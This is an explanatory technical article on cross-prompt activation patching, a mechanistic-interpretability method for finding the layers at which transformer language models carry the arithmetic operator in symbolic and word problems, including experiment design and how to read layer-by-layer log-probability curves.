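# Cross-Prompt Activation Patching for Locating Operator Information in Transformer Language Models

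## What does it mean to locate an operator inside a language model?

Cross-prompt activation patching is a technique for finding where a language model holds information that it uses. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of the intermediate numbers it computes, and inserts them into the model's run on a different prompt. If the model's answer to the second prompt changes in a predictable way, the saved numbers carried information that the rest of the computation uses. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies neural networks through their internal computations as well as their inputs and outputs.

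In arithmetic, the operator is the operation that a prompt calls for, such as addition, and the operands are the numbers it applies to. Suppose a model completes "5 + 3 =" with "8" and "5 − 3 =" with "2". The operands are the same in both runs, so at some point the model's internal state has to differ in a way that makes later steps add in one run and subtract in the other. That difference, whatever form it takes, is operator information. Training sets the model's weights, so nobody chooses where this information goes, and researchers have to find it afterwards. Locating an operator means finding the stage of the computation at which the difference is in place and showing that the later steps depend on it.

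### From a prompt to the next token

Almost every current language model is a transformer. The models in these experiments are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token at a time from left to right. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and each token in a prompt has a position. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*).

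Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, also known as the feed-forward block). Neither block replaces the vector at a position. Each computes an update and adds it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this, for position $i$ and layer $l$, roughly as

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l\big(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}\big)$$

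$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l\big(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\big)$$

This description omits a rescaling step before each block. The running vector $x_i$ is the residual stream at that position. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is any vector the model computes at one layer and one position.

The brackets in the two equations show which vectors each term takes as input. The attention term takes only the vectors at position $i$ and earlier positions. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in the block, gives those positions weights that sum to one and adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the stream at position $i$. The MLP term takes only the vector at position $i$, so it can transform the information already there, but only attention can move information between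 positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. Overwriting the stream at one position therefore discards everything the earlier layers had built up there.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position, the final token of the prompt, by an output matrix. The product is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

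$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Patching studies often report the natural logarithm of $p_t$, the log-probability. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 0.5 has one of about −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has one of about −4.6. A rise of 1 anywhere on this scale multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

### Operators in symbols and operators in stories

In "5 + 3 =", one token stands for the operator, but a word problem usually has no such token. "Mia has 5 apples and buys 3 more" calls for addition and "Mia has 5 apples and eats 3" calls for subtraction, though neither sentence names an operation. The central experiments in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) use pairs like this, in which the numbers stay the same and only the implied operation changes.

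The operator in a story problem depends on how the verb, the quantities and the question fit together. "Buys" often signals addition, but "Mia buys 3 apples and now has 5; how many did she have before?" calls for subtraction. So a state that carries the operator differs from one that carries the meaning of "buys", even if "buys" and addition occur together in nearly every problem in a dataset.

Suppose the model has to answer in a single token, without writing out any steps. It gets one pass through its layers, and the answer comes from the vector at the last position. In "5 + 3 =", the position of "5" cannot contain anything about "+" or "3", because they come later. The position of "+" can take in "5" but not "3". The position of "3" is the first that can take in both operands and the operator, but the prediction comes from "=", whose starting vector contains none of them. Attention has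 to bring them there. In a word problem, there may be a dozen positions between the last operand and the end of the question, and the model could compute a partial result at one of those and pass it on. Either way, the information that decides between "8" and "2" has to reach the last position while enough layers remain to turn it into an answer.

This is why researchers looking for operators often look at the last position. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, found that attention carries the operator and operands to that position, where MLP blocks produce the result. Cheng and colleagues found that in word problems the operator arrives slightly before the operands, a sequence they named abstract-then-compute. It also matters that the answer is a single token. If the tokenizer splits the answer, the model's next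 prediction covers only the first piece, and a patch may change a part that nobody measured.

### Reading a state and swapping it

Researchers have two standard tools for reading operator information from a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from activations. One could collect last-position vectors from a few thousand addition and subtraction problems and train a probe at each layer to tell the two operations apart. The first layer where the probe succeeds would be the candidate location. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to a vector from a middle layer, as if the computation had stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If "+" moves up the list at layer 14 of an addition problem, operator information seems to become available at that layer.

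Both tools can show that information is available, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, points out that a state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. For example, a probe that perfectly separates "buys" stories from "eats" stories may have learned to detect shops and meals, in which case it would score just as well on a model that couldn't add.

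The logit lens can also miss information that the model holds. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 correctly predicted that the word "plasma" would recur in a repeated phrase, yet the lens ranked the word low until the last layers. The model's state must have carried some record of the word all along, in a form that the output matrix does not translate into the word. So the lens may miss an operator that is in the state, or show one that plays no part in the calculation.

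A probe can read a variable from a model's activations along a direction that has little effect on the model's answer. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured both readability and effect in Pythia, a family of open models released with snapshots from training, at six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and eight points in training. At every size, from the first snapshot onwards, a probe could read the variable almost perfectly (it scored a positive example above a negative one at least 99% of the time). Xun then pushed the activations along the direction that the probe used. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and snapshot, this changed the answer no more than pushes of equal size in random directions. In four of the remaining five, it made the right answer less likely.

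That is strong evidence against inferring use from readability, though it covers only one kind of edit. Pushing activations along the probe's direction tests whether a direction that works for reading a variable also works for changing it. The model may well use the same variable through another direction that the probe didn't find, and Xun does not conclude that steering is impossible. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, and ranks those features both by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. So part of what a probe reads does drive behaviour, but you can't identify that part from the probe's weights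 alone.

Swapping states avoids the problem, because the model's own later layers do the reading. This is activation patching. The researcher picks an activation in a run on some input $x$, replaces it with one saved from another run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the outcomes. With $M$ for any measure of the output, such as the log-probability of one answer, Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a set of components $S$ as

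$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model and $\tilde h_S$ the saved activation. An unused leftover can be copied across as often as one likes and $s_S$ will stay at zero, however well a probe can read it.

The replacement activation has to come from a prompt that differs from the original in the information being tested. Ablation, a cruder method, sets the activation to zero, which removes all its information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate the difference in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations for that prompt reflect that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a location, and zeroing them could break the answer by removing any of this information. Replacing them with activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark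 but not the language, while using activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes the language but not the landmark.

For operators, the choice might look like this. The source prompt, whose state the researcher copies, is "11 − 7 =". The receiving prompt, whose run takes the copy, is "5 + 3 =". The researcher saves the vector at the last position after some middle layer of the source run and inserts it at the same place in the receiving run. There are three answers to watch for:

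- "8", the receiving prompt's own answer, suggests that the copied state carried nothing that mattered at that layer, or that later layers overrode it.
- "4", the source prompt's answer, suggests that the state already contained the finished result, or else the source's operands along with its operator.
- "2" is the interesting one. No prompt asked for 5 − 3.

To produce "2", the later layers must have subtracted, an operation that appears only in the source prompt, and they must have used the 5 and 3 from the receiving prompt. Those operands are still available because the patch changed only the last position, so attention in the layers above the patch can read them from the earlier positions. The composed answer is the one that applies the source prompt's operator to the receiving prompt's operands. A patch that merely damages the computation is unlikely to produce it, because damage should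 lower the probability of "8" but there is no particular reason for it to raise the probability of "2".

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which originated outside computer science and measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on their health. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated individual neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%; with "man" instead of "nurse", the figures become 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much one neuron contributes to that reversal, they kept "nurse" in the text and set only that neuron to the value it takes for "man". Meng, Bau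 and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and called it causal tracing. They added noise to the vectors for a subject such as the Space Needle, so that GPT-2 XL usually became less likely to answer "Seattle", and then restored one clean state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. A year later, Stolfo and colleagues applied the approach to arithmetic by swapping activations between questions that differed in their operands or in their operator, and Cheng and colleagues extended it to operators that a story implies but doesn't state.

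Locating an operator means finding the layers at which the vector at the last position carries it. In the lowest layers, this vector contains little beyond the final token, which both prompts may share. Near the top, it may already contain the answer. If the model ever represents the operator separately from the numbers, it does so in the layers between, and the experiment has to find those layers by patching one at a time.

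The method also has to show that the state carries the operator rather than the prompt's format, which includes its wording, length, notation, instructions and expected form of answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch carries over every difference between two prompts that the state at that point reflects, intended or not. Patching a state from "x − y" into a story about apples changes the operation, but it also replaces a state from a long prompt in words with one from a short prompt in symbols. The new state may also carry the expectation that the answer is an expression, when the story calls for a number. Any of these format differences could change the log-probability of "8" at some layer, even if the state carried no information about the operator.

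## How is a cross-prompt patching experiment built and run?

A cross-prompt patching experiment needs a model, two prompts and a few dozen runs. Suppose the source prompt is "5 + 3 =" and the receiving prompt is "11 − 7 =". The source answer is then 8 and the original answer is 4. The composed answer combines the plus from the source prompt with the numbers from the receiving prompt, so it is 11 + 7 = 18.

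Cheng and colleagues set out the procedure as an algorithm. With log-probabilities as the output and this pair as the input, it runs as follows:

1. Run the model on "5 + 3 =" and save the vector at the last position after every layer.
2. Run the model on "11 − 7 =" without interfering, and record the log-probabilities of "4", "8" and "18".
3. Run "11 − 7 =" again, but after layer $l$ overwrite the vector at the last position with the one saved from layer $l$ of the source run.
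4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
5. Record the log-probabilities of the same three answers.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every layer, and the whole procedure for every pair of prompts. Then average over the pairs, layer by layer.

If the source prompt $S$ has $n$ tokens and the receiving prompt $R$ has $m$, step 3 is the assignment

$$h_m^{(l)}(R) \leftarrow h_n^{(l)}(S)$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. The two prompts can differ in length, because the copy goes from one last token to the other, wherever those fall. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, counts three forward passes (complete trips through the layers) for a single patch: one for each prompt and one for the patched run. A sweep over Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, therefore takes 34 passes per pair, or 3,400 for a hundred pairs.

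When the results of two studies differ by one layer, the difference may come only from how they number layers. One layer's output is the next layer's input, as the notation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes explicit, so patching the output of layer 14 is the same as patching the input of layer 15. Some papers also count layers from 0.

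The averaging in step 6 can also mislead if a few story templates supply most of the prompts. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, average over the problems within each template first and then across templates, so that a template with many problems doesn't count for more.

### Why look for an answer that belongs to neither prompt?

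At a low layer, the copied vector contains little beyond "=", so the answer stays at 4. Near the top of the model, it contains the finished result, so the answer becomes 8. Between these depths, there may be a few layers where the last position contains the operator but not yet the operands. Patching at one of these layers copies "+", the later layers retrieve 11 and 7, and the answer becomes 18.

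Copying the source prompt's answer and transferring its operator both make the original answer, "4", less likely. A rise in "18" distinguishes them, because a copied 8 gives the model no reason to add 11 and 7. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Patchscopes* that after a patch, nothing else from the source prompt can enter the computation. Later layers may add to the patched vector, but only from the receiving prompt, "11 − 7 =", which contains no plus. Whatever made the model add must therefore have been in the one vector that the experimenter copied. That vector may not represent addition specifically. A vector that merely pushed the model towards larger numbers would also favour 18 over 4, so controls have to exclude that possibility.

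A fourth combination pairs the source prompt's operands with the receiving prompt's operator, giving 5 − 3 = 2. This answer would appear if the operands reached the last position before the operator did, so tracking "2" is an easy way to check which arrives first. Cheng and colleagues track only the other three combinations.

A copied state can also carry an intermediate result. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) patched states from questions about months into addition prompts in Llama. A question such as "three months after November" has the answer February, but a patch at the middle layers made the addition prompt produce 14, the sum 3 + 11 that the model computes along the way. With questions about hours, a patch at a later layer transferred the final hour instead. Checking the output only for the source and original answers would have missed the intermediate sum.

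Terminology varies between papers. Cheng and colleagues call the source prompt "clean", the receiving prompt "corrupted" and the composed answer the "target answer". "Corrupted" suits causal tracing, where noise corrupts one of the runs, but a receiving prompt such as "11 − 7 =" is intact. "Target" is more confusing, because *PatchLens* and several other papers use it for the receiving prompt.

### The same design with stories and translations

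Variengien and Winsor (2025) had already used composed answers outside arithmetic. *Look Before You Leap* studied prompts that contain a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about it. In an example from Variengien's summary of the work, the source prompt tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, so the source answer is "London". The receiving prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character, so the original answer is "Bob". When the experimenters copied the last position's state at a middle layer from the source prompt into the receiving prompt, the model answered "Paris", which answers the source prompt's question using the receiving prompt's story. They named the effect request-patching and wrote the composed answer as $R_1(C_2)$, the first prompt's request applied to the second prompt's context.

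In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, patches before layer 13 did not change the answer. Patches at layers 15 and 16 produced the composed answer as reliably as the model normally answers such questions, and patches after layer 27 produced the source answer. Variengien and Winsor repeated the sweep on 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, with 15 datasets that included translation, factual recall and code. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they tested, the composed answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. The effect also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied state did not depend on that order. The effect seemed to be absent in large models on one simple task, continuing repeated patterns.

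They built the datasets so that any request would work with any context, which guarantees a composed answer for every pair of prompts. Arithmetic nearly has this property already, but some divisions, such as 11 ÷ 7, have no whole-number answer. The operands of a receiving prompt therefore have to suit every operator the experimenter plans to insert.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did something similar with translation in Llama 2 7B. Their source prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian and their receiving prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. As they moved the patch up through the last position, the output changed twice:

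- Up to layer 11, the model gave the Chinese word for "lemon", the original answer.
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave the Italian word for "lemon", which neither prompt had requested.
- Above that, it gave the Italian word for "book", the source answer.

The output language had therefore reached the last position before the concept did. The remaining combination, "book" in Chinese, did not appear in this sweep. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues instead patched the last token of the word to be translated. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" when the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15. So they could change either the language or the concept without changing the other.

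In the arithmetic version, the operator replaces the output language and the operands replace the concept. The order may not be the same in every task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order of language and concept when models recalled facts.

### Choosing what the two prompts share

The simplest pair of prompts differs only in the operator, as in 5 + 3 and 5 − 3. Cheng and colleagues used such pairs to find candidate layers. Keeping the numbers fixed rules out the operands as an explanation for a change in the answer. It also makes the composed answer equal to the source answer, because 5 + 3 is 8 whichever prompt supplies the numbers. A patch at a high layer will therefore score perfectly by transferring an 8 that has already been computed.

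Changing the numbers as well as the operator separates the two answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) argues more generally that when both runs use the same question, a successful patch may carry a reusable signal or just that question's numbers and names, and that taking the source state from an unrelated question can distinguish these cases. The drawback is that the prompts differ more, so a patch at a layer where the state contains both the operator and the operands transfers both.

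Cheng and colleagues therefore also ran a symbolic version, in which the source prompt has letters instead of numbers. For example, the source prompt might be "Mia has x apples and eats y", which calls for x − y, while the receiving prompt calls for 5 + 3. The composed answer is then 5 − 3 = 2.

| Design | Source prompt | Receiving prompt | Original answer | Source answer | Composed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
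| Same numbers | 5 + 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Different numbers | 5 + 3 | 11 − 7 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Symbolic | x − y | 5 + 3 | 8 | x − y | 2 |

A symbolic source has no operand values and no numerical result, so a patch from it can't supply either. If "2" becomes more likely, the 5 and the 3 must have come from the receiving prompt. But in the source run the model is about to output the letter "x", the first token of its expression, and the copied state carries that tendency along with the operator. Cheng and colleagues expected this tendency to lower the log-probabilities of both numerical answers, and they left "x" out of their plots.

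They had a commercial language model write story templates for all these pairs, including 150 pairs for addition and subtraction and 150 for multiplication and division. In a typical pair, someone has x apples and either gets y more or gives y away. They then filled in one of 30 first names and, in the numerical prompts, whole numbers up to 50.

### Choosing the state to overwrite

The result also depends on which part of a layer the experimenter copies. Cheng and colleagues patched the outputs of the attention block, the MLP block and the whole layer, the last of which is the residual stream. Replacing the residual stream after layer 14 swaps everything that the first 14 layers have put at that position. Replacing layer 14's attention output swaps only that update and leaves the rest of the receiving prompt's state in place, including any information about "−" that layer 13 added. A residual-stream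 patch therefore tests whether information about the operator is present at that position by layer 14, while an attention patch tests whether layer 14's attention helped move it there. In Qu and Gomes' experiments, the effect of patching attention outputs spiked just as the effect of patching the full residual stream rose, which suggests that attention was responsible for the rise. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then patching smaller parts.

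The choice of position can reverse a result. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, copied states between three-digit additions in Llama-3-8B and counted how often the model then gave the source prompt's sum. Patching only the last position never transferred the sum up to layer 16 and always did from layer 17. Patching all positions except the last transferred it about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never afterwards. Both results are consistent with the information being at the earlier positions until about layer 16 and at the last position from then on.

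Qu and Gomes found the same crossing in longer word problems, using an 80-layer Llama model and pairs of problems that differed by one operation. They scaled the effect of a patch so that 0 means no transfer and 1 means full transfer. When they patched all the positions of the question, the effect fell from 1.00 before layer 22 to 0.21 at layer 36. When they patched only the final token of a worked solution added to both prompts, the effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. Because the two experiments scored different outputs, only the directions of these changes can be compared.

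In the running example, patching the whole question at a low layer would replace 11, "−" and 7 with 5, "+" and 3, so the model would answer 8 instead of the composed answer, 18. Getting 18 requires a patch that leaves the receiving prompt's operands unchanged. In a problem written in symbols, that could be a patch at the operator's token, but a story has no such token, which is another reason to use the last position. Patching a whole question also requires two questions with the same number of tokens. Qu and Gomes padded the shorter problem with a clause that adds no computation, which also ruled out the difference in length as an explanation for the effect.

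Some experimenters overwrite one layer, and others overwrite that layer and every layer above it. At the last position, only the one-layer patch makes sense, because the model's prediction comes from the top layer's vector there. Copying all the later layers would produce 8 whichever layer the patch started from. At earlier positions, a one-layer patch can be too weak, because the layers above keep adding updates computed from the receiving prompt, and later positions may attend to the patched position at several layers. Dumas and colleagues copied the state of the word to be translated at layer $j$ and all later layers because the last position seemed to take in the concept over several layers, from 16 to 20.

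Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, also patched many layers at once, so that later layers would not suppress a short-lived signal. They used number sequences in which the differences between neighbours repeat, so that the next number is the last one plus a difference seen earlier. Their receiving prompt was the number 100 repeated 29 times, so the composed answer was 100 plus a difference taken from the source. This answer became more likely when they patched the position holding that difference, from about layer 14 upwards. They also had to copy the final token's query, the vector that determines which positions attention reads from, because nothing in a row of 100s indicates which position to read. Such a large edit is useful for showing that the model can combine the number and the difference,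 but less useful for identifying a single layer, because a patch over layers 14 to 32 doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Choosing prompts and answers

Most studies keep only problems that the model can already solve. Yan used pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, as did Qu and Gomes, who had 3,763 such pairs. Variengien and Winsor filtered more coarsely, keeping model-task combinations with over 70% accuracy. Cheng and colleagues reported no results for Llama-3 8B on problems with two operators because it solved only 16.5% of them. If a model answers "11 − 7 =" with 5, it is unclear what computation the patch has altered. It makes sense to test "11 + 7 =" as well, because a model that can't add those numbers in an ordinary run is unlikely to do so after a patch, and we could then infer nothing about the operator from its failure to answer 18.

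Filtering can also catch faulty labels. Cheng and colleagues print an example template in which someone saves y gigabytes of photos to a disk with x gigabytes free and asks how much space remains. The story calls for x − y but is labeled as addition, and its partner, which calls for x + y, is labeled as subtraction. Labels like these would lead the experimenter to compute the wrong composed answer. If a model solved the story correctly, its answer would not match the label, and the filter would drop the pair.

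*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) instead chose problems that a model solved in one format, such as symbols, but failed in another, such as text. It then copied neuron activations from the solved version into the failed one to see whether they would repair the failure.

Some choices of numbers make a pair of prompts unusable. Because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, a patch that turns addition into multiplication leaves the answer to "2 + 2 =" at 4 whether or not it works. The same problem arises between subtraction and division, since 4 − 2 = 4 ÷ 2. Less obviously, if the source is 5 + 3 and the receiving prompt is 6 − 2, the composed answer, 6 + 2, is 8, the same as the source answer. The original, source and composed answers must all start with different tokens, since the model predicts only one token at a time. Dumas and colleagues similarly required the words they tracked to share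 no starting token.

This is easy to arrange in Llama 3. Yan reports that every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token in his prompts, which end with a space so that the answer starts a new token. Chowdhury and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 partly for the same property. However, the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) states that the Qwen tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the newer Qwen models as doing the same. *All for One* (2025), which examines how models do mental arithmetic at the last token, leaves out Qwen and Gemma because its methods need one token per number.

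Qwen tokenizes numbers digit by digit, so "18" and "11" both start with the token "1". If the patch makes the model more likely to output "1", the model may be starting to write 18 (the composed answer), 11 (an operand copied from the prompt), or any other number from 10 to 19. The log-probability of the first token can't distinguish these cases.

A different receiving prompt, such as 15 − 9 = 6, would help. Its composed answer is 24, whose first digit differs from those of the original answer, the source answer and all four operands. The experimenter could instead score both digits, by adding the log-probability of "1" to that of "8" given "1". But when the model predicts "8", the last position is the token "1", and the patch is one position earlier, at "=". The patch can then affect the prediction only through attention from the last position to the patched one, so the second digit tests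 something slightly different.

The copied state may not contain the second digit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition. In models that wrote their answers digit by digit, a linear probe at "=" could read only the next digit, and its accuracy on the other two stayed near chance at every layer. In models that wrote the whole number as one token, the probe could read all three digits by the last layer. These models wrote numbers units first, so that no digit depended on a later one. Qwen writes the leading digit first, and a carry from the units can change it, so computing later digits in advance would help Qwen more.

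Cheng and colleagues ran the experiment on both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and kept the numbers in their stories to 50 or below to avoid tokenization problems. This limit works for sums in Llama 3, but not for every product, because 40 × 50 = 2,000 takes more than one token. In Qwen, every number above 9 still takes more than one token, so a curve for "18" that scores only the first token is a curve for "1".

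## How are the layer-by-layer log-probability curves read?

A layer curve plots the log-probability of one answer against the patched layer. Each point comes from a separate patched run, so the curve doesn't follow a single computation through the layers.

### Three regimes at the last position

In the earlier example, the source prompt is "5 + 3 =" and the receiving prompt is "11 − 7 =". The original answer is 4, the source answer is 8 and the composed answer is 18. Both prompts end in "=", so before the first layer their last positions hold the same vector, and patching one into the other changes nothing. After the top layer, the model only converts the vector into probabilities, so patching there must give exactly the same probabilities as the source run.

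These fixed ends are a useful check on the code. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports full recovery or more at every layer of StableLM-2 1.6B, including the earliest, and treats this as a sign of a faulty patch. A patch at the first layer can't supply an answer that later layers have yet to compute.

When the patch is at an intermediate layer, the answer depends on what later layers still have to fetch from the receiving prompt. Suppose that the operator reaches the last position first and the operands a few layers later, as Cheng and colleagues hypothesised. A patch below both steps leaves the answer at 4, because later layers still fetch "−", 11 and 7. A patch between the steps replaces "−" with "+", but later layers still fetch 11 and 7, so the model answers 18. A patch above both steps brings in "+", 5 and 3, so the model answers 8.

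That last change can happen before the source run has finished its addition. Once the copied vector contains "+", 5 and 3, the remaining layers can compute the sum. Cheng and colleagues therefore predicted that the source answer's log-probability would rise as soon as the vector contained the operands, but would come close to 0 only at the layers that carry out the calculation.

The following log-probabilities are invented, for a model with six layers:

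| Layer patched | "4" (original) | "18" (composed) | "8" (source) | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | −7.0 | −6.0 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −6.0 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −4.5 | −5.8 | 4 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −4.0 | 18 |
| 4 | −4.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 8 |
| 5 | −6.5 | −4.0 | −0.2 | 8 |
| 6 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −0.1 | 8 |

The onset is the first layer at which the log-probability of the composed answer, "18", clearly rises. In this invented model, the onset is layer 2, where it goes from −7.0 to −4.5, although "4" is still the most likely answer. "18" overtakes "4" between layers 2 and 3, peaks at layer 3, and is overtaken by "8" between layers 3 and 4. Some operator information has therefore reached the last position by layer 2, and the operands arrive mostly at layer 4.

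At layer 4, after the peak, the copied vector still contains "+", and the log-probability of "18" falls only because the vector now also contains 5 and 3. The peak marks the end of a window in which the position holds the operator without the operands. It doesn't show where the operator is represented most strongly. If a model fetched the operator and operands at the same layer, there would be no window, and the answer would switch directly from 4 to 8. If it fetched the operands first, a patch in the window would produce 5 − 3 = 2. So a flat curve for "18" doesn't show that the model lacks operator information.

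The onset also depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses. Variengien and Winsor marked the boundaries of their regimes at 80% of the probability the model normally assigns to a correct answer, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead counts an effect as real if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, without correcting for the number of layers tested. Its model has 36 layers, so about two should pass by chance even if patching did nothing.

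A steep rise can hide a gradual process. In Variengien and Winsor's question-answering task, the share of composed answers jumped between layers 14 and 15 from none to the model's normal accuracy. They suspect that the model had been processing the question at earlier positions for several layers, and that the jump only shows attention moving the result. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes a related problem in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. Curves from patching the residual stream showed the model's intent (whether to rely on the text it was given or on its prior knowledge) switching after layer 16. A separate experiment on attention outputs was needed to show that attention had been bringing in this information since layer 13.

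### Patching the question gives the reverse pattern

By the same reasoning, if the experimenter overwrites every position except the last, the output should depend on the layer. At a low layer, the last position holds no information from the receiving prompt yet, so it receives "+", 5 and 3 from the patched positions and the model should output 8. At a middle layer, it already holds "−" but neither number, so it receives 5 and 3 and the model should output 2. At a high layer, it already holds "−", 11 and 7, so the output should stay at 4. The layer at which the patch stops changing the output therefore indicates when the last position has received the operator and both numbers.

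Qu and Gomes used these curves to separate operations from operands in an 80-layer Llama model. For pairs of problems that differed by one operation, the effect of patching the question had mostly disappeared by layer 36. For pairs that shared a story and differed only in their numbers, the effect was still 0.62 at layer 39 and dropped to 0.26 at layer 40. When they patched only the last position, the effect instead rose from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. The model seems to finish extracting the operations from the question a few layers before it extracts the numbers.

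Their score tracks only the original answer. A value of 1 means that this answer has become as unlikely as it is in the source run, but doesn't show which answer replaced it.

### When the source prompt contains letters

A symbolic source changes the shape of the curves because the copied state also raises the probability of "x", and raises it more when a higher layer is patched. For example, if the source story calls for x − y and the receiving prompt is "5 + 3 =", the original answer is 8 and the composed answer is 2, and both lose probability to "x".

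Suppose the log-probabilities of "8" and "2" are −0.1 and −6.0 in the unpatched run, and a patch at some middle layer moves them to −5.0 and −3.0 (again, these numbers are invented). Both answers are now unlikely, with "2" at only 5%, but "2" has gone from being 365 times less likely than "8" to being 7 times more likely. The gap between the two indicates a change of operator, while the level of "2" alone might suggest that the patch had mostly failed.

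The gap between the log-probabilities of "2" and "8" is informative only in the middle layers. At the top layers, the patched run reproduces the predictions of the symbolic prompt, which contains neither 5 nor 3, so the receiving prompt does not affect which answer is more probable.

A reversed gap could also come from a general preference for small numbers. Running the swap in the other direction as well, from x + y into 5 − 3, can test for this. The composed answer is then 8, which a preference for small numbers would make less likely.

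### The same patch under different scores

Researchers summarise these curves with several scores. The logit difference between two answers $a$ and $b$ equals the difference between their log-probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \ln p_a - \ln p_b$$

because both probabilities share the same denominator in the softmax formula, and it cancels. The normalized effect expresses any such measure $M$ as a fraction of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

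$$E = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{receiving}}}{M_{\text{source}} - M_{\text{receiving}}}$$

It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the patched run matches the source run. Cheng and colleagues used it, with the logit difference as $M$, for pairs of prompts with the same numbers, and switched to plain log-probabilities for their cross-prompt curves. Finally, the flip share is the fraction of $N$ pairs in which the composed answer $c_i$ becomes the model's first choice:

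$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_t\, p_t^{(i)} = c_i\big]$$

Applied to the invented six-layer model, with "18" as $a$ and "4" as $b$, the scores come out as follows:

| Layer patched | Log-probability of "18" | Probability of "18" | Logit difference, "18" minus "4" | Normalized effect | Is "18" the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.0 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.00 | No |
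| 2 | −4.5 | 0.011 | −4.3 | 0.35 | No |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.670 | 2.1 | 1.22 | Yes |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0.301 | 3.3 | 1.38 | No |
| 5 | −4.0 | 0.018 | 2.5 | 1.27 | No |
| 6 | −6.5 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 1.00 | No |

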